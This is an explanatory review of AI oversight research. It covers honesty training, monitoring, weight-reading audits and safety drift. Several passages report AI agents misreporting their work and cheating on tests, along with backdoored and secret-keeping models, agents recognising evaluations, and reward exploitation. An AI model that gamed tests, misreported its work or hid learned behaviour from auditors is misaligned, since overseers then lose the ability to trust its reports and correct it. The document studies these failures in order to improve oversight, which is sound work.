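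Unfortunately, the safer version's honesty hardly carried over to other situations. In one test, the researchers presented a right or wrong answer as the model's own, told the model to defend it and hide any mistake, and then asked whether it was true. They scored the model by subtracting the rate at which it disowned right answers from the rate at which it disowned wrong ones. The model trained on supplied errors scored 48 points. The one trained on its own errors scored 5, the same as without the honesty training. The gap between the two models was larger when they played a tutor with a hidden goal, such as obtaining the user's email address.

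Chaurasia and colleagues could not explain this. They suspected that the model believed its own mistakes, so admitting them taught it nothing about lying. But training on errors it gave 13% of the time worked no better or worse than training on errors it gave 65% of the time. All the results come from one model and mostly from one training run each. If they hold more widely, the engineer's plan to train the agent on its own checked papers may not work, because it resembles the version that failed to spread.

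Researchers at Anthropic had more success training models to be honest in ordinary conversation. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52% across five test settings that differed from the training data, three of which used models that had learned to lie. However, this training seems to help only if the examples include questions the model would otherwise have lied about, so training the agent on papers it would have written honestly anyway would help little.

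*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized models on plausible but false reasoning led to little dishonesty on unrelated matters, even when the false statements contradicted what a model knew. This is reassuring, but if honesty isn't one general trait, rewarding it in one area may not do much to improve it in others.

Another approach trains a separate part of the model to report honestly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the main model works. Training the persona can't change the main model's answers, so it avoids the factual errors that self-report fine-tuning causes. Developers could switch the adapter on after an experiment and ask the persona what happened.

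### Agents' reports on their own work

Current agents do not report reliably, even where lying would be easy to detect. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review sets of files and explain how they had scoped the review. The files fit within each model's context, and the instructions did not encourage lying. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

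Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 622 of those (80%), they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Claude Opus 5 admitted leaving files unread in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3 of 59. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

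A program can compare such claims with the log using very little compute, so developers could audit nearly all of them during training. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that training pipelines check reports separately from the work. One agent in that paper passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed its code to the wrong branch. Rewarding the agent for passing tests would have reinforced that report.

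Asking models to be honest has mixed results. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs in which a database query had never returned, followed by a question that depended on the missing data. When asked directly whether any data were missing, the model said yes every time. When asked only the original question, it left out the problem in 73 of the 100 logs. Adding "Be honest in your response" reduced this to 9, but most answers mentioned the problem as a caveat and still used the outdated data.

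Rocchia also asked for a structured record alongside the answer, with a section for anything unresolved. The record mentioned the missing data in 30 logs, and in all 30 the answer mentioned it too. In the other 70, the record stated that nothing was unresolved. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because OpenAI trained its model to confess and asked for the confession after the answer, while Rocchia only asked for the record. It suggests that asking a model to list unresolved problems does little good without such training.

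An instruction to be honest may do even less when it conflicts with the agent's goal. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents represented employees who had confidential reasons for avoiding a colleague. To get its preferred task, an agent had to mislead the others, reveal the reason or refuse to explain. Of 100 agents told in one sentence to be honest, 28 made false claims and 38 misdirected the others, compared with 30 and 34 without that sentence. An agent trying to make its schedule look good faces a similar conflict.

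### How human science rewards honest reports

Scientists also depend on reports of experiments they didn't see, so some safety researchers have asked which incentives from science could work for AI. Rewarding models only for outcomes encourages them to make discoveries but not to disclose them.

Training a model against a grader or a debate judge rewards convincing output, much as peer review rewards work that convinces reviewers. Peer review works well in mathematics, where reviewers can check the argument. In several other sciences it has rewarded p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a publishable result. The engineer's agent did something similar when it reported the best of its ten runs.

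Much progress comes from people who care about a problem, work on it for years and share what they find, including their failures. Developers could imitate this by giving a model a lot of computing time to work on a problem and then training it on what it worked out. But this relies on the model's good faith, which honesty training is supposed to produce.

Researchers who joined the discussion were even more doubtful about institutions. One had watched colleagues become less honest over time. They never stated falsehoods, but they oversold results and left out awkward details, such as having chosen a chemical because it was cheap. On this view, science works mainly because it attracts unusually honest people. Another participant noted that in philosophy, where experiments and markets can settle little, good faith may be the only one of these mechanisms left.

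Markets pay people for being right before the outcome is known, as when an investor funds an inventor years before the idea succeeds. The AI version would train one model to forecast results and reward another for evidence that changes the forecasts. Suppose the forecaster gives the new schedule a 20% chance of beating the baseline in a large test. If the agent publishes all ten runs and the forecast rises to 60%, the agent earns a reward immediately. The forecaster's reward depends on the eventual test, which gives it an incentive to ignore evidence that is merely persuasive.

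Not every forecast needs a test. One proposal for human science is to choose a few papers at random for thorough evaluation decades later and let people trade on the verdicts until then. A scoring rule shows why this can work. Suppose the agent states a probability p that its finding would survive replication, and the engineer replicates a random share r of findings. For each one she tests, the agent loses (p − x)², where x is 1 if the finding survives and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent really believes the probability is q, stating p costs it an extra

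r(p − q)²

on average. Stating q is therefore best for any r above zero, however small. The incentive shrinks with r, though. An agent that states 90% when it believes 30% loses an extra 0.072 if the engineer tests one finding in five, and 0.0072 if she tests one in fifty. If a confident paper earns it more than that elsewhere, it will still exaggerate.

Another participant, who designs markets for AI systems that do mathematics, said that without any tests, agents that reward one another's claims can settle on an arbitrary convention. For example, they could all call true claims false and false claims true, and every agent would receive the same rewards as before. The participant proposed including a small number of claims that experiments can test and feeding the results into the rewards, so that agents lose rewards by following the reversed convention. This was still a hypothesis, which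 the participant had not yet tried even on artificial data. It also requires agents to treat all claims alike. If they can tell which claims nobody will ever test, such as claims about a river's pollution on one past night, they can keep the reversed convention for those claims and report accurately on the rest.

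## Reading what a model has stored in its memory or weights

Even when rewarded for honesty, the agent still chooses what it reports, so the engineer may want to look directly at what it has stored. The agent has now run its ten training jobs, so the results may be in its notes or, if developers have retrained it on its own experience, in its weights, where elicitation could recover them. The notes are easy to read, but the weights are much harder, and most research on reading weights has used facts that the researchers put there themselves.

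### Notes that people can read and edit

The engineer can edit the agent's notes, so she can measure how much a note matters by giving the agent the same task with and without it. If the agent picks the new schedule only when its notes include the line "new schedule beats baseline, 70.8 against 70.0", that line caused the choice.

A program can do some of the filtering, such as deleting any experiment note that doesn't name a run on the cluster's job list. The 70.8 line would pass this check if it named its run, because that run exists. A stricter rule, that a note must give the average of all runs with the same settings, would change 70.8 to 70.2. This works only because the program checks a job list that the agent can't edit, since the notes may not mention discarded runs.

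Notes can also be hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra tracked unfamiliar games in a shorthand of its own, and an entry like "avoid S7" means little to someone who doesn't know what S7 was. The engineer could test whether people can understand the notes by asking a colleague and a fresh copy of the agent to each use them for the next task. If only the copy succeeds, the notes probably contain information that people are missing.

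If developers train the model on its notes, as in online experiential learning, they should filter the notes before training, because deleting a false lesson from the notes afterward doesn't remove it from the model.

Even careful reading of the training text can miss what a model will learn from it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that developed a preference for cats after other researchers trained it only on sequences of numbers, which never mentioned cats.

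### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer who kept a checkpoint from before the training can compare it with the one from after. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives billions of small numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Minder and colleagues instead compared activations, the values that a network computes while it processes a text. They ran both versions on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the training and calculated the average difference

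δⱼ = mean( h_after,ⱼ − h_before,ⱼ ),

where h is the activation halfway through the network and j is one of the first five positions in the text.

They turned δ into words in two ways. First, they inserted δ into a prompt that leads the model to repeat an item, and recorded the words it produced. For the model trained on numbers, these included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". Second, they added an enlarged copy of δ to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they did this to a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began recommending high-growth stocks.

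The full test covered 33 models whose training the researchers knew. An agent built on GPT-5 received these clues, could ask each model five questions, and had to work out what the training was about. It found the right general subject for 91% of the models, while an agent without the clues managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent was less successful with details. It scored at least 4 on a five-point scale, which required specific facts, for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without the clues.

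The method works this well partly because the training was narrow. If every example is about baking cakes, a model can predict the examples better by always leaning toward cakes, even at the start of an unrelated text. When the researchers removed this lean, the models did worse on their training data, and two of the three models tested did better on ordinary text.

Mixing in ordinary text weakened the traces considerably, even with only one ordinary example for every ten about the planted subject. With equal amounts, none of the agents averaged more than the score for naming the right topic. In one of the three models, mixing also left the planted facts poorly learned, so there was less to find. Broad training, the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left few traces or none.

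An agent that learns from a month of varied work probably resembles the mixed case. The engineer could ask for a separate update and checkpoint for each project, which should make the comparison easier but might damage the model's other abilities. She would still be more likely to learn that an update was about training schedules than to learn whether it contained 70.2 or 70.8.

### Training a model to describe its own update

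Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to put their own updates into words. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of one model M, each on a subject they had chosen, so that copy i had the weights M + Δᵢ and a known description yᵢ. They then trained a single adapter A for all the copies, to minimize

Σᵢ −log P( yᵢ | q, M + Δᵢ + A ),

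where q is a fixed question, such as what topic the model was trained on. With the adapter switched on, each copy should answer with its own description. The researchers tested the adapter on updates that it had not met in training.

The tests used two kinds of update. In the first, the model learned to refer to a hidden topic, such as the NBA, but only when a message began with a secret code. In the second, it learned 100 invented news stories about one event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and the adapter had to produce a headline that none of the stories contained. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 100 new updates of each kind.

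| | Hidden topics | News events |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news events | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked well, but only on its own kind of update. The topic adapter did about as well as someone who knew the secret code and could ask the model 20 questions using it. But when the researchers trained an adapter to report the code itself, it failed on all 100 test updates for each of five models. They suggest that working backward from a behaviour to its trigger may be a harder problem, like recovering a password from its scrambled form. An overseer could therefore learn that an agent has picked up a habit without learning when it will appear.

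Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got much wider generalization with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training updates. They also added a stage that favours accurate descriptions over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had each learned one concerning behaviour and learned to deny it. An investigating agent made ten guesses about each model. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals.

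The adapter was worse at finding the cause of a behaviour. Researchers had given one model a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in its reward model. With the adapter, the model admitted 16 of 52 related behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned the goal that connected them. The adapter also produces false positives. On two models that deliberately underperform on tests, it reported such behaviour in 33.0% of answers, but it also did so in 15.8% of answers from models that misbehaved in other ways. If one model in ten deliberately underperforms, a single such report raises the probability that a model is doing so from 10% to only about 19%.

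When a behaviour was added also affects how often it comes up in an adapter's answers. Two behaviours that researchers added after training an adapter came up in 22% and 26% of its answers, but the rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviours were already in the model on which the researchers trained the adapter. A developer who wants to know what an agent learns during a job should therefore train the adapter on a checkpoint from before the job began.

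Most of this work concerns behaviours, but the engineer wants to know about facts. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, tested both with a 14-billion-weight model. They kept only facts that the model couldn't state before an update and could state after it, so any failure would come from the reading, not the learning. The prompt gave no hint of the subject. They also taught the reader to say when there was nothing to report by training it on empty and random updates.

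On new updates, the reader scored 16% for behaviours and 2% for facts on Pass@100, which usually counts a success if any of 100 attempts is right. On that definition, the engineer would have 100 descriptions of each update, and none would be correct for 98% of the facts. The reader did pick up some information, because the correct description was more probable with the update it described loaded than with another update of the same type. The difference was 0.1255 in log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), which makes each token about 13% more likely.

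The adapter trained on news events did far better, but its task was easier. It always had to name an event, and a hundred stories covered each event.

### Secrets that a model has learned to keep

Sometimes the overseer knows roughly what to ask, but the model won't answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information and deny having it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another follows instructions written in Base64, a simple encoding, but refuses to decode them. The third gives advice suited to a user of one sex but denies knowing the user's sex. Its training data never stated this, so the model had to infer it from the answers it learned to give.

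A smaller AI model, the auditor, then used various tools to guess each secret. The most effective method was to write the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With this method, the auditor identified the encoded instructions and the user's sex more than 90% of the time, though random guessing would get the user's sex right half the time. The secret word was harder to extract because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

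Reading the model's activations also helped, though less. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the model could refuse without using it, so its activations often held no trace of it. The activations were more informative in ordinary conversations, where the model needed the secret to answer well. This suggests the engineer should inspect the agent's activations while it does something that depends on the finding, such as choosing a schedule for its next run, rather than while she asks about it.

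An early version of the experiment made the activation tools look much better than they are, because the training data for two of the models was too narrow and left the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues describe. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the data. They warn that secrets acquired through long and varied training may be even harder to find.

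### Planted facts and real discoveries

All of these researchers knew what they were looking for. Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret each model had, and in one case it only had to choose between two answers. But after a month of experiments, the engineer doesn't know whether the agent's most important new knowledge is about schedules, a fault in the cluster or her own reviewing habits. If she did, she could often ask the agent about it. The updated models in the *Imprint Reader* experiment could answer questions about their new facts, and the reader failed because it wasn't given the questions.

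The researchers could also check the answers against a key. If a reader reports that the agent has learned to take smaller steps at the end of training on large models, the engineer has no key and would have to look for the experiment behind the claim, or run one.

Even a perfect reading method would reveal only what the model had learned, which may be false. Several of the models Minder and colleagues studied had learned invented facts, such as a false rule about the oven temperature for cakes, and the method looks for these the same way it looks for true ones. If developers retrain the agent on its own paper, an accurate description of the update would include the misleading 70.8% figure.

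An overseer can estimate how much a method for reading a model's memory or weights misses. Before relying on the method, she could take a spare copy of the agent, add twenty made-up findings to the experience it trains on, and count how many the method recovers. If it recovers three and then finds nothing in the real agent, that is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. The estimate is reliable only if real discoveries leave traces like those of the made-up ones, and a discovery spread over hundreds of experiments may not.

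### Chess concepts that AlphaZero taught itself

The clearest case of researchers extracting knowledge that did not come from human text is in chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from its network and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

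They treated a concept as a direction v in the space of the network's activations. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through possible continuations and prefers one line of play to the others. The researchers looked for the sparsest v, meaning roughly the one with the fewest non-zero entries, such that

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t,

where z⁺ are the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. Such a v measures something that AlphaZero's chosen plan has more of. Reversing the inequality finds things that the plan avoids. To concentrate on advanced ideas, the researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

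This produced many candidate concepts, so the researchers checked whether each could be taught to another AI. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than a fifth of the test positions. They trained it on some positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others. These students improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter kept only concepts that the researchers could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

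In the test, each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not tell the grandmasters what the concepts were. They divided the puzzles at random between the first and last phases, so memorizing solutions would not have helped, and the last set should not have been systematically easier.

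All four improved. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the one who scored highest before the lesson went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but treating each concept as one observation gives at least 0.32 from their counts. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain would still be about 2.7 standard errors above zero.

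This is good evidence that the grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. Unlike the AI students, the grandmasters had no comparison group that studied random positions, so they may simply have learned to look for strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is a reasonable standard in chess, where AlphaZero is much stronger than people, but an engineer has no such authority to consult on training schedules.

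The method also did not produce an explanation. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, so that Black would advance a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The researchers could teach the concept and can explain this plan, but they concede that it is hard to say what the plan has in common with the concept's other examples.

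### Reporters that say what a person would believe

An overseer would usually prefer an answer in words. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center in 2021, explains why such an answer may be unreliable. It describes a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, because that helps it predict the footage. The problem is how to train a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions about it, to mention the tampering.

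Developers would naturally train the reporter on cases where people know the truth, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One, which ARC calls the direct translator, reports what the model represents. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. It is much like the evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues later studied.

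Training may even favour the simulator. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. If that mapping is complicated, imitating a person's judgement may be simpler and faster.

ARC offered prizes for ways around this and published counterexamples to the entries. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary or depend on the model's internal state, since a simulator might give the same reassuring answer whenever the footage looks fine. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state to generate random numbers. If a person watching clean footage would put the chance of tampering at 1%, this reporter says "tampered" in a random 1% of cases. Its answers vary and depend on the internal state, but they contain no information about the tampering. Unsupervised elicitation gives the reporter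 no human labels to imitate, but the human answer may still be the most coherent one for a model that learned from human text.

The same thing could happen with the engineer's agent. Suppose she trains a reporter on experiments she has checked, and the agent's activations represent that a test set overlaps with its training data, but the logs look fine. A direct translator would mention the overlap, while a simulator would give 70.8%, because she would conclude that from the logs.

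Adapters that describe weight updates are also reporters, and they are trained on descriptions that come from people. Chen, Lin and Shao compared matching and mismatched updates and found some evidence that their reader uses the weights. But the comparison can't rule out that the reader uses them to predict what a person would conclude about the update.

The risk grows when a model forms concepts that people lack. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from AlphaZero's activations, so much of its knowledge overlaps with ours. But the overlap may shrink in a network's deeper layers, where it does its most advanced work. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the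 centre could be identified with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. This doesn't prove that better concepts have replaced the human ones, but it suggests that translating a network's knowledge into human terms gets harder with depth, while imitating a person does not.

The chess researchers avoided translation by teaching with examples and testing on new positions. The engineer could similarly study pairs of schedules that the agent has ranked, predict the winners of new pairs herself, and then run the schedules to check. If her predictions improve, she has learned something about schedules, even if neither she nor the agent can put it into words.

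## Keeping checks valid while a deployed system goes on learning

The engineer's checks apply to the agent as it was when she ran them. If the company retrains the agent on its own experience every night, or lets it add to its notes, the agent she relies on next month will differ from the one she tested.

A test of a frozen model stays valid because people use the same model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) suggests that a test of a learning system gradually loses validity. Each interaction may change the system a little, and eventually the test results no longer describe the system in use.

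### How a test result goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from its users. Some are security researchers, so it becomes better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody intended that. Others complain when it refuses their requests, and most of them turn out to have legitimate reasons for asking, so it learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognize the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and to behave more cautiously in response.

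An assistant that recognizes tests could hide the other two changes. The engineer's agent could learn from months of feedback that she never repeats experiments on the largest models. No test before release could have revealed this, because the agent had not yet worked with her.

An agent's behaviour can change greatly even if its weights stay the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent worked through a set of ordinary software repairs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Testing the model without its notes would still have shown a 99.4% refusal rate.

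In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave leading models a history of past actions and the feedback each had received. In one scenario, refunds had led to good customer ratings, and the agent began offering refunds that nobody had requested. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had worked before but harmed the user or the business. The researchers wrote the 40 histories, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in real use.

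Testers therefore need to include an agent's memory in their tests. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that this is difficult before release. Testers could write an artificial memory as long as a real one, but it would probably lack the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of work. After release, the engineer can avoid this problem by testing a copy of the agent with its real notes, but she has to repeat the test as the notes grow.

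### Testing trajectories instead of snapshots

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), propose testing how a system changes over time. They distinguish three levels of continual learning, according to whether a system learns in its context, its stored notes or its weights. At each level, the system's answer to a request x comes from the distribution

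p( · | z, x ),

where z is the system's current state, including its context, notes and weights. In a frozen system z is always the same, so a test result continues to apply. In a learning system z changes with each interaction, and two copies that start out identical diverge as they serve different users.

A deployed system's full state is too complicated to evaluate directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Both can drift. The effects of safety training may fade, or a change in one propensity may affect another. For example, rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality also made it mention goblins more often. A system may also specialize in one field and get worse at others, lose abilities over a long session, or gain an ability nobody tried to teach it. Ordinary use can cause any of these changes,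 and so can an attacker who sends the system a carefully chosen series of requests.

Before release, developers would run many copies of the system in a sandbox for long periods. Some copies would receive scripted inputs, some would talk to simulated users who react to their answers, and others would choose their own tasks. At regular intervals, the developers would switch off learning and test each copy's capabilities and propensities. They would then use the records from these runs to train a monitor that predicts, from a system's current state and upcoming inputs, how its behaviour will change. After release, the monitor would warn them when a copy seemed likely to become dangerous.

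If the developers run 300 copies and none becomes unsafe, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of copies would become unsafe under the same conditions. If 10,000 customers each have their own copy, that bound still allows for up to 100 unsafe copies. Customers will also give their copies tasks that the sandbox never included.

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out two deeper problems, both familiar from physics. A learning system may be chaotic, so that two nearly identical copies come to behave very differently and forecasts fail beyond a certain point, as they do for the weather. It may also have several stable patterns of behaviour. If every sandbox run settles into a harmless pattern, the developers learn nothing about a harmful one that only rare inputs would trigger. A single run can reveal a harmful pattern, but no number of harmless runs can rule one out.

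Nobody has yet built the full system of sandboxes and monitors, so it is not known how serious these problems are in practice. The closest example the researchers cite is a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context. They recommend starting with today's memory features and designing learning methods that are easier to forecast.

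### How much safety training survives further learning

Researchers have measured the loss of safety training more thoroughly than other kinds of drift. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 harmless school mathematics problems. Afterward, the model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. The damage depends heavily on what the model learns. The model complied with 46.4% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on code, and with only 6.2% after fine-tuning on film reviews.

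Their most reliable remedy keeps a small set of safety examples and a record of how the model responded to them before the new training. During fine-tuning, the model minimizes

CE( f(x), y ) + λ · ‖ f(x′) − z′ ‖².

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the new task. In the second, x′ is a stored safety example, z′ is the original model's raw output on it, and λ sets how strongly training keeps the model's output close to z′. With 250 stored examples, the model complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after the mathematics training. It scored 22.0% on the mathematics test, compared with 24.8% without the remedy.

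The method also worked when a tenth of the new training data was deliberately harmful, lowering compliance with harmful requests from 76.7% to 2.3%. But the model also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Other remedies were less dependable. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for safety left compliance at 44.8% even without harmful data. Another method, which kept the model's internal representations close to the original but stored no safety examples, worked well until harmful examples made up a fifth of the data, when compliance rose to 55.6%.

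A deployed system would learn many things in succession. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They found that the training examples with the largest gradients, which would change the weights most, did the most damage to safety. Their method discards examples with unusually high or low error, then trains on the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the stages of training.

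| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection of examples | Examples with moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

This is a substantial improvement but not a full recovery. In a related experiment, the original Qwen2.5 and Llama models complied with 2.1% and 3.2% of harmful requests. The method needs 51% more computing, but it requires no stored safety examples.

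The method may have another drawback for an agent that makes discoveries. Gradients are large when the model's prediction is far from the training target, as is likely with a surprising experimental result. Filtering out these examples could remove the new knowledge that the developers most want to keep. Bach and colleagues tested only established subjects, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

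Both studies used small models and a few separate rounds of fine-tuning, whereas Cursor can update its coding model every five hours.

### Bounding, gating and reversing updates

Cursor's process is an example of an update gate. According to Jackson and colleagues, after each round of training on users' reactions, the company runs a set of tests on the new version and releases it only if nothing has become significantly worse.

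The model still learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor used to discard examples with incorrect tool calls, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. The tests in a gate cover only what somebody thought to include, so developers also need to watch for unexpected changes in the model's behavior during use.

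A gate should compare each new version with a fixed reference copy as well as with the previous version. Suppose the engineer's company rejects an update if the agent's score on a safety test falls more than one point below the previous version's, and each update lowers the score by half a point. Every update would pass, and at one update every five hours, the score would fall by about 16 points in a week. If the company also compared each version with the one it originally tested, it would reject the third update.

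Random error complicates both comparisons. If the true score is 95% and each version answers a different random sample of 1,000 questions, a harmless update will score more than a point below the previous version about 15% of the time. The company could use a larger test, but it should not retest a rejected update until it passes, because a harmful update could eventually pass by chance.

The agent must not learn from the test. If learning stays on, the agent could save the questions in its notes or learn to recognize a test. The company can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off and then deleting the copy. The company also needs new questions from time to time, so that it doesn't gradually select for agents that do well on one particular test.

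Developers can also limit how far a system may move from the version they tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this limit a drift bound and suggests that crossing it should automatically trigger a new evaluation. Choosing a measure of distance is difficult. Shao and colleagues saw safety decline gradually when a model trained on tasks it had set itself, but Bach and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety collapsed abruptly once the weights left a certain region. A small change near the edge of that region could do more harm than a large one in the middle. Crossing the bound is therefore a good reason to retest, but staying within it doesn't prove that a system is safe.

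A developer can set a maximum length for a system's notes or delete everything added to them since a certain date. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that systems should stop accumulating experience once forecasts of their behaviour become unreliable, and that a monitor should be able to pause learning or undo it.

Developers can undo an update by restoring an earlier checkpoint, but this also removes any true findings the agent has learned since then. If the developers have archived the agent's lessons as text, they can delete the bad ones and train the old checkpoint on the rest. If the agent learned directly from rewards, there may be no such list, and in that case they must choose between losing the knowledge and keeping the fault. The developers also have to restore or review the agent's memory files, because a restored agent that reads the faulty version's notes may repeat its behaviour.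 Other agents may have copied those notes too.

### Cheating learned from teammates

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to measure how readily agents copy cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade it to write code that treated the test inputs specially, and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, usually by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

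Most of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's previous program and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw a cheating program marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams produced the cheats themselves and agents may cheat more on some problems than on others. A third of agents also cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a later experiment that controlled the file's contents, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated,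 and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without that line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Agents seem to treat the acceptance label partly as permission, and the code itself also shows them how to pass a test they could not pass honestly. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from the shared file, but has not tested this.

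The timing of warnings mattered. After an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already labeled as accepted in the file. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see its six neighbours' latest programs, without labels, and one agent in each network always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this difference may again come from the problems, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat would tempt its neighbours too. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated stayed at 12%.

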